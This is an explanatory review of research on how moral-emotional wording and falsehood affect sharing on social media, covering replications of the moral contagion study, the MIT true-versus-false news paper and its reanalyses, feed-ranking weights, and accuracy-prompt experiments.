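Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the 2017 study with 849,266 messages and found a ratio of 1.15 per moral-emotional word. They preregistered the replication, so they could not pick the most flattering model afterwards. Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, lists the replication's five topics as Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, Donald Trump's border wall, the ban on transgender soldiers, the killing of George Floyd, and masks in the pandemic.

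The researchers then pooled all the data they could find, 27 studies from five laboratories with 4,821,006 messages. The published estimate from Brady and colleagues is an incidence rate ratio of 1.13, with a 95% interval from 1.06 to 1.20. An earlier version gave 1.12, so some sources cite 12%. On the logarithmic scale of the regression, 1.13 is about two thirds of the original effect. A tweet that would otherwise average 2 retweets would average 2.26 with one moral-emotional word, compared with 2.4 under the 2017 estimate.

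The interval from 1.06 to 1.20 is for the average across studies, and individual studies vary far more. If the 27 studies were independent and equally weighted, an interval that wide would imply that most single studies fall between about 0.8 and 1.6. The ratios in Burton and colleagues' six collections, which ran from 0.89 to 1.28, fit that rough range. In the next political argument, moral-emotional words will probably help posts spread, but they may have no effect.

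*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, reports that the effect of moral-emotional wording depended on whom users blamed. Such wording spread widely when users blamed individuals. The effect was weaker on questions of governance and could reverse after adjustment for very active users. Ordinary accounts gained the most from emotional language, while verified and institutional accounts gained little.

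### Measuring morality with a language model

The word lists are a further weakness, because every study that uses them shares their mistakes. Burton and colleagues compared a model built on the 2017 lists with human judgements of whether a tweet expressed something moral. The model scored 83.2% for #MeToo tweets and 51.7% for a collection of hate speech, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Such uneven accuracy could make results vary between topics even if the underlying effect were constant.

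A language model can classify a message as a whole instead of looking up its individual words in a list. In 2025, Brady and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to identify moral-emotional content, and again found that messages containing it were shared more.

In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, GPT-4.1-nano, to reanalyze the three original topics and Burton and colleagues' six collections. Moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine, all except the Women's March and same-sex marriage. In #MeToo, the ratio rose from 0.91 with the word lists to 1.92 with the model.

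Some of their ratios are above 3, and they conclude that the word lists underestimated the effect. That comparison is shaky because their word-list figures for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 ratios for purely moral words, while those for COVID-19, the Mueller report and #MeToo match Burton and colleagues' ratios for moral-emotional words. The model was also only slightly better than the lists at spotting moral tweets, with 72% accuracy against human labels compared with 68% and 70% for two versions of the moral list. The positive direction of the effect in seven collections is stronger evidence than its estimated size.

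### Does the wording cause the sharing?

The replication and the pooled estimate establish that tweets with more moral-emotional words get more retweets on average, and that this was not peculiar to three topics or one laboratory. They do not answer the XYZ objection, because a result can replicate even when the explanation for it is false. Across Burton and colleagues' six collections, the unweighted geometric mean of the ratios is 1.03 for both moral-emotional words and the letters X, Y and Z. This tie means little because a word and a letter are different units. Still, pooling more collections of the same kind would not tell the two explanations apart.

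Factors other than wording may explain why these tweets spread. An outrageous event leads people to write "shame" and also gives them a reason to retweet, so tweets about it might spread even if they were worded calmly. A tweet that calls something evil often names a political opponent too, and readers may be reacting to the name. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* controls for this possibility by including counts of words that refer to each party in the same regression as the moral-emotional words. In *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*, Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel attribute the spread of moral-emotional content to people's motives, their attention and the design of the platform, including the way feeds reward engagement.

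Experiments can separate the effect of the wording from that of the event because the researcher changes only the words. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) concluded from a set of experiments that moral-emotional expression raises people's intention to share. Strong partisans were the most eager to share such messages, but brief attempts to make people more conscious of their political identity had mixed effects. These experiments are the best evidence that the words themselves increase sharing, and they answer the XYZ objection, which collecting more tweets could not do. But they measured what people said they would share, so part of the 13% in the field data may still come from the events, the people tweeting and the feed rather than the words.

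Burton and colleagues point out that "contagion", in the strict sense, means that people become more likely to adopt a behaviour the more often they encounter it. Retweet counts do not measure how often a person had seen moral and emotional language before, or whether it changed how that person wrote.

### Truth and persuasion

The 2017 study did not check whether the tweets were true. It counted "shame" the same way in an accurate report of a politician's bribe and in an invented one, so the finding doesn't show whether false messages contain more moral-emotional words. *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) offers some related evidence, reporting that misinformation sources provoke more outrage than credible news does. The 2017 study also did not test whether moral-emotional tweets take retweets away from calmer ones.

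A retweet is also weak evidence that the reader changed their mind. Most of the extra sharing was among people on the author's own side, who may have agreed already. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments, people saw partisans who shared moral-emotional messages as more committed to their own side, but less open-minded and less worth talking to across the political divide. Wording that gets more retweets from the sharer's own side may therefore reduce their influence over everyone else. Rathje and Van Bavel describe a related "paradox of virality", in which widely shared content is often not widely liked.

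Petitions allow a more direct comparison, because signing one is a separate act from sharing it. Stefan Leach and colleagues studied more than a million posts that linked to Change.org petitions, in research that PsyPost covered in 2025. Waldron reports that moral outrage predicted how widely a petition spread, but not how many people signed it.

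## True and false news on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) sorted messages by whether they were true, which the studies of emotional and moral wording did not do. The three MIT researchers searched Twitter's archive from 2006 to the end of 2016 and concluded that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". Their paper is the main source for the popular idea that lies spread faster than the truth online. People often cite it with the wrong numbers or apply it to far more news than the sample contains.

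### From fact-checks to cascades

The researchers collected verdicts from the archives of six fact-checking websites, including Snopes and PolitiFact. They put the verdicts on a five-point scale and counted the bottom two points as false, the top two as true and the middle one as mixed. Where two sites had checked the same rumour, they agreed 95 to 98% of the time. They disagreed only when one rated the rumour mixed and the other rated it "mostly true" or "mostly false".

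People may reply to a dubious tweet with a link to a fact-check, so the researchers collected the roughly 500,000 English tweets that linked to one of the six sites and kept those that replied directly to another tweet. The fact-check supplied the verdict on the tweet being replied to, and that tweet and its retweets formed a cascade. A program compared the tweet with the fact-check's headline, people inspected the doubtful cases, and the researchers removed 10,331 poor matches. They then searched for other tweets with the same image, link or text, which added copies that nobody had answered with a fact-check.

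The dataset contained 126,301 cascades: 82,605 false, 24,409 true and 19,287 mixed. These came from 2,448 rumours, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and 259 mixed. A rumour can have many cascades because each person who tweets it independently starts a new one. The paper's abstract refers to about 126,000 "stories", and the summary in *Science* to 126,000 "rumors", so it is easy to mistake the number of cascades for the number of rumours.

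False rumours averaged 49 cascades and true rumours 50, so false rumours did not get more independent tweets. The two kinds of rumour differed in how many people retweeted each tweet.

### Size, depth, breadth and speed

| | False cascades | True cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one retweet | 38.6% | 25.2% |
| Average number of users | 43 | 8 |
| Largest number of users | 46,895 | 1,649 |
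| Greatest breadth | 29,527 | 1,559 |
| Greatest depth | 24 | 12 |

The first two rows are calculated from counts in the paper's supplement. The number of users includes the person who posted the original. Most cascades of both kinds got no retweets, so a small number of very large cascades raise the average to 43.

The researchers compared true and false cascades using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The statistic was 0.134 for size, depth and breadth. This equals the gap in the first row of the table (38.6% against 25.2%), so true and false cascades differ most in whether anyone retweeted them at all.

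The test's p-values are close to zero, but they make the result look more certain than it is because cascades of the same rumour resemble each other. The researchers also published standard errors that allow for this. Using those, the gap in average size (0.313 against 0.186 on a logarithmic scale) is about 2.4 standard errors. That is decent evidence, but the gap could have been quite different with another set of 490 true rumours.

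The most quoted result on speed is that the truth took about six times as long as falsehood to reach 1,500 people. According to the journalism institute Poynter (2018), PBS reported this under a headline saying that false news travels six times faster. But the largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so the truth's time must come from cascades of 1,500 to 1,649 users, of which there were probably only a handful. A typical true story never gets near 1,500 people, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast such stories spread. The claim that the truth took 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10 has the same weakness, because the truth never went deeper than 10 according to the paper's main text, although a table in the supplement lists a maximum of 12.

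Politics widened the gap. The share of cascades with at least one retweet was:

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Political rumours | 62.7% | 37.0% |
| All other rumours | 26.5% | 17.6% |

False political rumours also reached 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false rumours reached 10,000. But true political rumours did better than false non-political rumours (37.0% against 26.5%). By this measure, whether a rumour was about politics mattered more than whether it was true.

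### "70% more likely"

Accounts with many followers get more retweets, so the researchers checked whether false rumours came from bigger accounts. People who spread false rumours in fact had fewer followers, followed fewer people, tweeted less, had joined more recently and were less often verified.

They then fitted a logistic regression to 3,724,197 opportunities to retweet a rumour, controlling for these characteristics of the original tweeter. The coefficient for falsehood was 0.535, and $e^{0.535} \approx 1.71$, which is the source of the claim that people were 70% more likely to retweet falsehoods. The comparison group included mixed rumours as well as true ones.

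The 70% is a change in odds, as are several of Berger and Milkman's percentages. A change in odds is close to the change in probability for rare events but not for common ones. If users retweeted a true rumour on 15% of occasions, an odds ratio of 1.71 would imply that they retweeted a false one on 23%, which is 54% more often.

At least 17% of the occasions in this dataset must have ended in a retweet, because the regression's reported log-likelihood (−1.717 million) would otherwise be impossible. That is far above the rate for ordinary viewing. If each share reached 100 people, the reproduction number of 0.5 that Goel and colleagues fitted to Twitter would mean one retweet per 200 views. The occasions therefore cannot be a full count of the people who saw each rumour, and the 70% is not a clean measure of transmissibility. The direction of the difference is still informative, because false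 rumours got more retweets despite starting from smaller accounts.

### Novelty and the replies

Since the accounts didn't explain the gap, Vosoughi and colleagues proposed that the novelty of the content might. Novelty here means how much a message differs from what its receiver has recently seen. New information is more useful for decisions, and passing it on makes a person look well informed.

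They measured it in three steps.

1. They picked 4,769 users who had retweeted a rumour, 3,870 of them a false one and 899 a true one. They then drew 24,577 tweets at random from what the accounts these users followed had posted in the preceding 60 days.
2. They trained a topic model on 10 million tweets. The model learns 200 topics from words that tend to occur together, and it describes any tweet as a mixture of them.
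3. For each user, they compared the rumour's mixture with the mixture of the earlier tweets. One of their three measures, information uniqueness, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two mixtures, so 0 means the same mixture and 1 means no topic in common.

Suppose there are only three topics and a user's feed is 70% sport, 20% politics and 10% health. A rumour that is 60% sport, 30% politics and 10% health has a novelty score of 0.02, and one that is 10% sport, 10% politics and 80% health has a score of 0.72. False rumours were clearly more novel than true ones on all three measures of novelty, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.134 for cascade size.

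The measure has weaknesses. It uses about five earlier tweets per user to represent two months of reading, and it detects new topics rather than new claims. For example, a false report that a well-known footballer has died would surprise a football fan, but it would score low because the fan's feed is already full of football.

The bigger difficulty is that all 4,769 users had retweeted something. Testing whether novelty makes people share would also require people who saw a rumour and didn't share it. The data show that the false rumours people retweeted were further from their usual reading than the true ones. An alternative explanation is that news outlets had already covered many of the true stories, so these were in users' feeds before the rumour arrived. The researchers wrote that they could not claim novelty causes retweets or is the only reason for the gap.

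They also examined replies to see whether users themselves found the false rumours new. A program matched the words of each reply against a list of about 140,000 English words that people had linked to eight emotions. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise (statistic 0.205) and more disgust (0.102). Replies to true rumours expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust, but those differences were small (0.06 or less).

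The surprise in replies to false rumours fits the novelty account, and the disgust fits what Heath and colleagues found for urban legends. But people who reply are not necessarily the people who retweet, and some repliers were objecting, so part of the surprise may have been disbelief. Replies to false rumours contained 13% more words of dissent, and the researchers found the rumours through replies that linked to fact-checks.

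### What removing the bots does and doesn't imply

Automated accounts might have produced the whole pattern. To test this, the researchers used BotOrNot, software that scores each account from 0 to 1 for how much it behaves like a bot. Their main analysis excludes accounts that scored 0.5 or more, about 13% of the total. They then repeated it with the bots included and with stricter cut-offs. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, and the last column shows the difference between false and true cascades in average size on the logarithmic scale.

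| Accounts removed | False cascades with a retweet | True cascades with a retweet | Gap in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 31.9% | 0.173 |
| Score 0.5 or more (13% of accounts) | 38.6% | 25.2% | 0.127 |
| The same, plus all cascades that bots started | 31.9% | 20.8% | 0.090 |
| Score 0.4 or more (27%) | 26.0% | 20.6% | 0.037 |
| Score 0.3 or more (54%) | 25.5% | 19.3% | 0.022 |

Removing the bots at the standard cut-off reduced the average size of both true and false cascades by about a quarter. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that bots speed up true and false news about equally, and that humans are the reason false news spreads more than true news.

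That conclusion is reasonable for the standard cut-off. Bots still accelerated the spread of both true and false rumours, and made up 14% of the accounts in false rumours against 10% in true ones, though the conclusion is sometimes misreported as a finding that bots don't matter. The researchers also wrote that all their findings hold at the stricter cut-offs. The direction does hold, but in the last row the gap is smaller than its standard error.

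This result is hard to interpret, because a cut-off that labels 54% of accounts as bots must be removing many real people. The gap may shrink because the software removes the humans who most like false rumours, or because subtler bots were spreading those rumours. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* gives the second explanation some support, since in its data the automated accounts that spread fake news were much more active than those that spread other news.

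None of this is evidence about AI agents. The bots of 2006 to 2016 predate today's language models, and a script that retweets whatever its owner lists does not evaluate the claim.

### Claims that somebody bothered to check

The sample included a rumour only if a fact-checking site had investigated it and somebody on Twitter had linked to the result. Undisputed stories, such as football scores, presumably make up most true news, and the study did not measure how they spread. Poynter complained that the BBC, PBS and Reuters had presented a finding about fact-checked claims as one about news in general, and reported that Aral, one of the paper's three authors, had confirmed on Twitter that the finding covered only fact-checked claims.

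How fact-checkers choose claims can also distort the comparison between false and true ones. Suppose 1,000 false and 1,000 true claims spread equally well, with 100 of each getting 1,000 shares and the other 900 getting 10. Fact-checkers investigate every false claim that goes viral, because it looks dangerous, and 10% of everything else. They would then have checked 190 false claims, averaging 531 shares, and 100 true claims, averaging 109. False claims would seem to spread almost five times as well, about the ratio in the real data (43 users against 8), even though there was no difference between the full sets. The bias could also run the other way, if fact-checkers pick true claims that sound too strange to be true and spread for that reason.

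To address this problem, the researchers built a second sample of rumours that none of the six sites had checked. They ran a rumour-detection program over about 3 million English tweets from June to December 2016 until it had found 300 candidates. They dropped 131 that were not rumours or that a site had already covered. Three students independently investigated the remaining 169, which had 13,240 cascades, and all three agreed on 90% of them. In this sample, 26.8% of false cascades and 16.1% of true ones had at least one retweet, and the false ones were again larger, deeper and broader.

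No fact-checker chose these claims, so the worry illustrated by the invented example doesn't apply to them. Poynter's objection still applies, because ordinary news is missing here too. The program picked up stories that were already visible on Twitter, and the students threw out whatever wasn't a rumour. The 169 rumours also all come from seven months around one American election. The finding should therefore be limited to contested claims on Twitter, among which the false ones spread more.

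### Cascades of equal size

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false news cascades were larger, deeper, broader and more "viral" in shape than true ones. Bigger cascades tend to be deeper and broader, so Juul and Ugander, in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, paired each true cascade with a randomly chosen false one of the same size and dropped the cascades that had no match. Among the pairs, the differences in depth, breadth and shape almost entirely vanished, which suggests that they mostly reflected the difference in size.

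The reason is easiest to see in a simple model of contagion, which Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, uses to explain the result. Everyone who shares a post goes on exposing others to it until they drop out. If each share leads on average to $r$ new ones, the next event is a new share with probability $r/(1+r)$ and a drop-out with probability $1/(1+r)$. A finished cascade of $s$ people has had $s-1$ new shares and $s$ drop-outs, so the probability of one particular tree $T$ is

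$$P(T) = \left(\frac{r}{1+r}\right)^{s-1}\left(\frac{1}{1+r}\right)^{s} c(T)$$

where $c(T)$ depends on who copied whom and in what order, but not on $r$. For two trees of the same size, everything in front of $c(T)$ is identical. If we look only at cascades of 100 people, then, $r$ cancels out, and a more infectious post produces the same mix of shapes as a less infectious one.

The value of $r$ does change how often a post reaches 100 people. Cascades of exactly 100 people are about 18 times as common with $r = 0.55$ as with $r = 0.5$, though very rare in both cases. So a 10% difference in the rate of passing on can be hard to see in the average cascade, even though posts with the higher rate can make up most of the largest cascades.

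The equal-size result therefore suggests that people passed on false news at a higher rate than true news. If false news had spread differently, for instance through long chains of friends while true news went out from a few large accounts, the shapes would still differ after matching for size. The method can detect such differences. When Juul and Ugander applied it to the videos, pictures, news and petitions that Goel and colleagues had studied, the shapes still differed.

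In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander recommends making people less likely to pass on false stories, because restraining large accounts or flagging long chains of shares would slow true and false news equally.

The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so the false cascades with tens of thousands could not be matched with true ones of that size, and nobody knows whether a true story that big would spread the same way. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) reanalysed the original cascades and found that resharing fell off faster with time for false rumours, but faster with depth for true ones. A single constant $r$ for each kind of news is therefore probably too simple.

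The equal-size result has been misread in both directions. The journalist Daniel Engber told his Twitter followers that a reanalysis had shown the MIT paper to be wrong, then retracted the claim days later in *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study* (2022). Juul and Ugander confirmed that false cascades were larger, and disputed only that their shape was a separate finding. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* cites Juul and Ugander as showing that cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. They did find this for petitions and videos, but they found no substantial difference between true and false news cascades of similar size.

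### People or the ranking

How often a story is passed on depends both on how many people see it and on how likely they are to share it once they do. On a platform that ranks posts, the algorithm controls who sees the story. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) argue that sharing records alone therefore cannot separate human preference from the platform's choices.

Researchers rebuilt the ranking code that X published in 2023. It predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways and adds up the predictions, giving a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Because the score is a sum, more likes and retweets, which are quick, can make up for fewer replies, which take longer. A post with a 1% chance of a reply, 3% of a retweet and 10% of a like scores 0.215. One with a 0.2% chance of a reply, 9% of a retweet and 20% of a like scores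 0.217, so the two rank about equally.

Ranking posts by a weighted sum of predicted engagement helps posts that people like and retweet but have little to say about. In Li and Gao's collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to low-credibility websites, compared with 46% for posts linking to high-credibility websites with the same total engagement. In their simulations, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between the two groups. The gap narrowed when the ranking fully amplified only posts with enough predicted replies and quotes. These ranking results come only from simulations, and the study rated the credibility of websites, not individual claims.

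Ranking probably can't explain much of the 2018 result, because Twitter showed posts mostly in chronological order until early 2016. But ranking matters a great deal when applying that result to X today. Li and Gao note that low-credibility posts do not necessarily get more engagement overall.

### Other platforms and later years

The best-known contrary result predates the MIT paper. In a 2014 study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, Friggeri and colleagues found little difference in depth between true and false rumours, and more shares per rumour for true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues set this aside in a footnote because the sample was smaller, it missed the growth of false news after 2013, and more shares need not mean deeper or faster spread. The second reason is fair, but the first is odd, since their own sample has only 2,448 rumours.

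*Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) cites a study of Reddit that found a pattern like Vosoughi's. But that study compared conspiracy posts with science posts, and either kind can be true or false.

Whether false news spreads more than true news on Twitter depends on who checks it. *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2022) found that false COVID-19 rumours were more viral than true ones on average. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found the reverse among 15,256 tweets that ordinary users had checked in the pilot of Community Notes, where tweets rated misleading got about 37% fewer retweets than tweets rated not misleading. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* also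 found, in later data, that misleading posts spread less.

Selection probably explains much of this conflict. Only 872 of the 15,256 tweets, or 5.7%, were rated as not misleading. Volunteers have little reason to write a note confirming that an obscure tweet is accurate, so the accurate tweets in the collection are likely to be prominent ones. The misleading tweets came from accounts with 41% fewer followers on average. But the difference in spread remained in the later data after controls for account influence, so account size cannot fully explain it.

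Kauk and colleagues studied how often a story comes back after its first burst of attention, using about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories. A story's falsehood alone did not reliably predict how many peaks of attention it had. Ambiguity, a verdict somewhere between true and false, was the stronger predictor, although even their best model explained only a small part of the variation. In Vosoughi's data, cascades of mixed rumours were less likely than true ones to get any retweet (21% against 25%), but a few very large ones made their average size bigger (16 users against 8). The two findings are compatible, because a half-true story may return year after year even if most tweets about it are never retweeted.

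Other studies also report that false news spreads through networks with a distinctive shape. *Contrasting Misinformation and Real-Information Dissemination Network Structures on Social Media* found that true and false tweets about the Zika virus in 2016 differed on every network measure. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages*, argue that the difference appears even in the first stages of spread. These findings conflict with Juul and Ugander's only if the researchers compared cascades of the same size.

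### False stories and their corrections

The claim that spread beats accuracy has four steps. Vosoughi and colleagues give most support to the second, which is that false messages have more of the trait that helps messages spread. Their evidence for this step is good when the messages are contested claims on Twitter and the trait is novelty. Their evidence for the first step is weaker, because they had no comparison with people who saw a novel rumour and ignored it. Their main result, that false rumours got more retweets, holds whatever the trait is.

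The study can't show the third step, displacement, in which a false version of a story takes readers away from the true version. Each rumour has one verdict, so the data only allow comparisons between false rumours about some events and true rumours about others.

*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* counted how often people shared links to fake stories and to articles debunking them during the 2017 French presidential election. The fake stories averaged 27.3 shares and the debunks 7.1, and the totals imply there were about 179 stories. Both kinds of link were rare among the 60 million tweets collected, with links to fake stories appearing about once in 12,000 tweets. The count may miss debunks by newspapers other than *Le Monde*, whose list the researchers used.

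However, even a ratio of four to one does not mean that the fake story displaced corrections. People who shared the fake story might never have shared a correction, and without the fake story there would have been no correction to share.

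## Whether people weigh accuracy when they share

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours got more retweets than true ones, but their data can't show why people shared the false ones. People may have believed them, not stopped to think about whether they were true, or not cared. These explanations lead to different predictions about what people would do if prompted to think about accuracy first, and psychologists have tested those predictions in surveys and on social media platforms.

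### Judging a headline and sharing it

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 36 political headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, to about 1,000 Americans who had a Facebook or Twitter account and were willing to share political content. Half of the headlines were true stories from mainstream outlets, and half were fabrications that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. Half favoured Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to judge whether the headlines were accurate or to say whether they would consider sharing them.

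| Answer | Increase when the headline was true | Increase when it suited the person's politics |
|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | 55.9 points | 10.1 points |
| "Would consider sharing" | 5.9 points | 19.3 points |

When people decided which headlines to share, politics mattered more than truth, although truth mattered more when they judged accuracy. Participants rated 18.2% of the false headlines that suited their politics as accurate, but would have considered sharing 37.4%. For example, one false headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 members of a migrant caravan with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 15.7% thought it was accurate, but 51.1% would have considered sharing it.

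People are fairly good at telling true news from false when asked to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, reports that people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher for accuracy than false news. If the ratings follow bell curves, people would rate a random true item above a random false one about 79% of the time.

Different people answered the two questions in Pennycook and colleagues' study, so the gap does not show that any one person wanted to share a headline they thought was false. People can also say they would consider sharing a headline and never share it. But Pennycook and colleagues note that Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, found a similar pattern in what people actually shared, with political alignment predicting sharing much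 better than truth did.

### Confusion, preference and inattention

The gap between what people judge accurate and what they share suggests that confusion about the facts does not fully explain why people share falsehoods. A separate survey of 401 Americans gives some evidence against one alternative, that people knowingly share falsehoods because they care more about their side winning than about accuracy. Respondents rated accuracy as a more important reason to share something than whether it was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics, though they may have overstated how much they value accuracy.

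Pennycook and colleagues proposed that people do value accuracy but often don't think about it while scrolling. In a simplified form of their model, the appeal of sharing a post is

$$U = a_1 \beta_1 (\text{accuracy}) + a_2 \beta_2 (\text{political fit}) + \dots$$

where each $\beta$ is how much the person cares about a quality, and each $a$ is 1 if the person is thinking about that quality and 0 if not. Suppose somebody gives accuracy a weight of 3 and political fit a weight of 2, and sees a false headline (−1 for accuracy) that suits their politics (+1). If they think about both, the total is −1 and they don't share it. If they think only about politics, the total is +2 and they do.

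To estimate how much each explanation contributes, the researchers asked one group only whether they would share each of 24 headlines. A second group rated each headline's accuracy immediately before making the same decision. If $F_c$ and $F_t$ are the fractions of false headlines that the first and second groups would share, then

$$\text{inattention} = \frac{F_c - F_t}{F_c}$$

and the remaining $F_t / F_c$ divides into headlines the sharers had rated accurate (confusion) and headlines they had rated inaccurate (preference). Inattention accounted for 51% of the false sharing, confusion for 33% and preference for 16%.

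These percentages are uncertain because the main analysis included only 398 people and the researchers thought of this breakdown after running the experiment. The gap between inattention and confusion could be due to chance (p = .098). People who have just called a headline false may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would share it. The formula would then count deliberate sharing as inattention, so preference probably accounts for more than 16%.

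### Asking about accuracy first

Three of Pennycook and colleagues' experiments used a subtler test. Some participants first rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly to help with a different study. They then said how likely they were to share each of 20 or 24 political headlines. If people share falsehoods knowingly, the accuracy question should not change their answers.

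The prompt did change their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share false headlines fell by 0.055 in the first experiment (727 people) and 0.058 in the second (780 people), while willingness to share true ones barely changed. The third experiment, which used a sample closer to the American population, showed a similar improvement. Another group in that experiment rated how funny a headline was, and that made no difference. The prompt had the largest effect on the headlines that other people had found least believable, as we would expect if it makes people consult their own judgement.

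The researchers summarise such results as "sharing discernment", the willingness to share true headlines minus the willingness to share false ones. The prompt doubled discernment in the first experiment, though this partly reflects a low starting point. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled all 20 of their group's prompt experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. Discernment rose by 0.038 from a base of 0.053, an increase of 72%. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10%, and willingness to share true ones did not reliably change. Pooling every experiment, published or not, guards against selective publication, though all the experiments came from one group. The prompts had no detectable effect on the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

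In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021) independently replicated an experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), in which an accuracy prompt had nearly tripled discernment. They found no effect with 701 people (p = .67), so they recruited more, as planned. With 1,583 people in total, they found an effect about half the original size (p = .017, not corrected for having looked twice). The prompt made people less willing to share false headlines, whereas in the original experiment it had made them more willing to share true ones.

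Other tests give a mixed picture of who responds:

- *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* is a collaboration between researchers who disagreed about whether prompts work on Republicans. They ran 70 versions of an analysis of 21 experiments. Prompts improved Republicans' discernment in all 70, but worked significantly better on Democrats in half of them.
- *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* used COVID-19 headlines. The prompt reduced sharing of false claims by 9.4% overall. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, adds that it did not help in countries where people professed more belief in misinformation.
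- In *Good news or bad news*, a small study of high school students, the prompt reduced willingness to share false headlines from 3.85 to 3.29 and true ones from 3.80 to 3.44. The students became more cautious about everything and no better at choosing.

### Tests on Twitter and Facebook

People's survey answers may not match what they actually share, so Pennycook and colleagues also tested the prompt on Twitter. They set up accounts with names like "CookingBot" and followed people who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. About 8% followed back, which allowed the accounts to send them private messages. The researchers then messaged 5,379 users to ask how accurate a non-political headline was. They randomised the date of each message, so that on any day they could compare users who had just received one with users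 who had not yet received one.

Fact-checkers rated the news sites' trustworthiness from 0 to 1, giving Infowars 0.02, Breitbart 0.16 and the New York Times 0.93. The links these users shared beforehand averaged 0.34. In the 24 hours after the message, the average rose by an estimated 4.8% on days when users posted at all, roughly the effect of switching one link in 50 from Breitbart to the New York Times. The improvement came from plain retweets and not from posts to which users had added their own words, which fits the idea that people retweet without much thought.

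The researchers planned a different analysis for almost every wave of data, then realised that none of the plans handled missing data correctly. They therefore ran 192 versions of the analysis, and 82% showed a significant improvement. Another limitation is that the ratings describe whole sites, so a true Breitbart story counts against a user and a mistaken New York Times story counts in their favour.

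*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two much larger trials that delivered the reminders as advertisements. In one, researchers at Meta randomised 33 million American Facebook users. Fact-checkers, a panel of users or Meta's software identified the misinformation. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first ad reduced the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6%, or about 6 fewer sharers per 10,000 people. The trial found no detectable effect over the whole three weeks, in which users saw about three such ads.

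The Twitter trial showed users about three ads a day for at least eight days. Active sharers of low-quality content shared 3.7% less of it, or an estimated 6.3% less among those who saw any of the ads. A further experiment on 81,290 less active users found no effect.

| Test | Participants | Change in sharing false or low-quality content | Change in sharing other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand's 20 surveys | 26,863 | −10% | +1.5% (not significant) |
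| Roozenbeek and van der Linden's survey | 1,583 | −7% | −3% (not significant) |
| Facebook ads, first hour, recent sharers | about 2.1 million | −2.9% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Twitter ads, active sharers | 75,763 | −3.7% | −0.4% (not significant) |

The survey percentages are based on average willingness to share, shifted so that the lowest possible rating is zero, while the field percentages are based on counts of posts.

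In the earlier worked example, a false story with a 10% advantage in sharing lost that advantage when about 9% of its would-be sharers decided not to share it. The survey effects are close to that level, and the field effects are smaller. Lin and Pennycook argue that small reductions can still compound, since a post that nobody shares cannot reach the next set of readers. That is right, but the size of the effect depends on how well the story was already spreading. If everyone cut their sharing by 6.3%, a story that averages 0.5 new shares per share would lose 12% of its reshares, and one that averages 0.9 would lose 40%.

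A reminder is also cheap to add to an AI agent's instructions, but nothing in these trials indicates how an agent would respond.

### Outrage and unreliable sources

Inattention does not explain why false stories in particular would do well. Heath and colleagues' study of disgusting legends and Berger and Milkman's study of angry articles suggest that false stories could do well by provoking stronger feelings, but neither study sorted its material by truth. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, come closest to connecting strong feelings with falsehood. They studied moral outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived wrong, in responses to 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets.

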